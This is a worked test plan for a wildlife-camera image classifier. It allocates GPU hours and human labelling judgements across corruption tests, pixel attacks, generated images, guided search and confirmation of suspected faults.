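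### A test plan for ten kinds of animal

Suppose a wildlife organisation has a classifier that sorts pictures from its forest cameras into ten kinds of animal. All the figures in this plan are assumptions unless the text gives a source. The tester has

- 12 hours on one graphics processor
- 1,000 human judgements, each from one person who names the animal in one picture
- 5,000 labelled held-out photographs and a large supply of unlabelled camera pictures.

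Running the classifier takes 0.01 seconds, one step of a pixel attack takes 0.02 seconds, and generating an image takes 2 seconds. Guided search takes 100 seconds per failing test, close to the times Weissl and co-workers measured for HyNeA.

| Part | Machine time | Judgements | What the tester may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New camera pictures | Seconds | 250 | The error rate on pictures from these cameras |
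| Corruptions | 1.0 h | 50 | Accuracy for each corruption and severity |
| Pixel attacks | 2.8 h | 0 | The share of photographs on which the attack caused no error |
| Prompted conditions | 3.0 h | 350 | How much each condition changes the failure rate on generated pictures |
| Guided search | 4.2 h | 150 | Single failing tests and suspected faults, but no failure rate |
| Photographs of a suspected fault | Seconds | 200 | Whether the fault also occurs on photographs, and how large it is |
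| Spare | 1.0 h | 0 | |

The tester draws 230 new camera pictures at random and keeps about 20 judgements for second opinions on pictures where the person and the classifier disagree. Eleven errors among the 230 would give an error rate of 4.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 8 percent. If the rate is nearer 15 percent, ordinary pictures produce plenty of failures, and the tester should drop the guided search and use its judgements on more camera pictures.

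Applying the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities to the held-out photographs produces 375,000 test images. People check that the animals are still recognisable in 50 of the most severely corrupted images. If noise or compression at the level these cameras produce causes a large drop, the developer should fix that first, because rerunning the test takes only an hour and needs no further human judgements.

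**Pixel attacks.** The attack takes 500 steps on each of 1,000 photographs. The resulting accuracy is an upper limit, since a stronger attack might find more errors. If nobody outside the organisation can alter the files, 100 photographs are enough to compare versions of the classifier. If outsiders can upload pictures, this part should also get the 4.2 hours set aside for guided search. That is enough to certify 150 photographs with 10,000 copies each, if the organisation is willing to use the smoothed classifier.

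**Prompted conditions.** The tester generates 900 plain pictures and 900 for each of five conditions, such as snow or a rear view, with 90 pictures of each animal in every set. Sets of this size would usually reveal a rise from 2 to about 5 percent, according to the sample-size formula used for the flies, with 2.58 in place of 1.96 to allow for five comparisons.

Human judgements limit this part more than machine time does. If the classifier and the generator err as often as in the earlier example with 10,000 images, 4.7 percent of the pictures will look like failures. The 5,400 pictures would then produce about 256 apparent failures, leaving 94 judgements for pictures that passed. Using all 12 hours to generate pictures would produce about 1,000 apparent failures, and checking them would use up every judgement in the plan.

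The tester should first check 50 randomly chosen generated pictures. If more than five show the wrong animal, the tester should change the prompt or the generator before checking the rest.

The guided search produces 150 failing tests, 15 for each animal. If 79 percent keep their label, as Weissl and her co-workers found for HyNeA, about 118 will be usable. If fewer than half of the first 30 keep their label, the tester should stop and use the other 120 judgements for the prompted conditions.

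**Photographs of a suspected fault.** Suppose the generated tests suggest that the classifier fails on deer seen from behind. The tester uses the spare hour to generate up to 1,800 more pictures that vary the view while keeping the background similar. People then confirm the animal and the view in 200 real photographs, 100 from behind and 100 from other angles. Samples of that size would usually reveal a drop in accuracy from 90 to 75 percent. If the earlier parts suggest no fault worth checking, people should judge 200 new camera pictures instead, which would narrow the interval for the error rate to about 3 to 7 percent.
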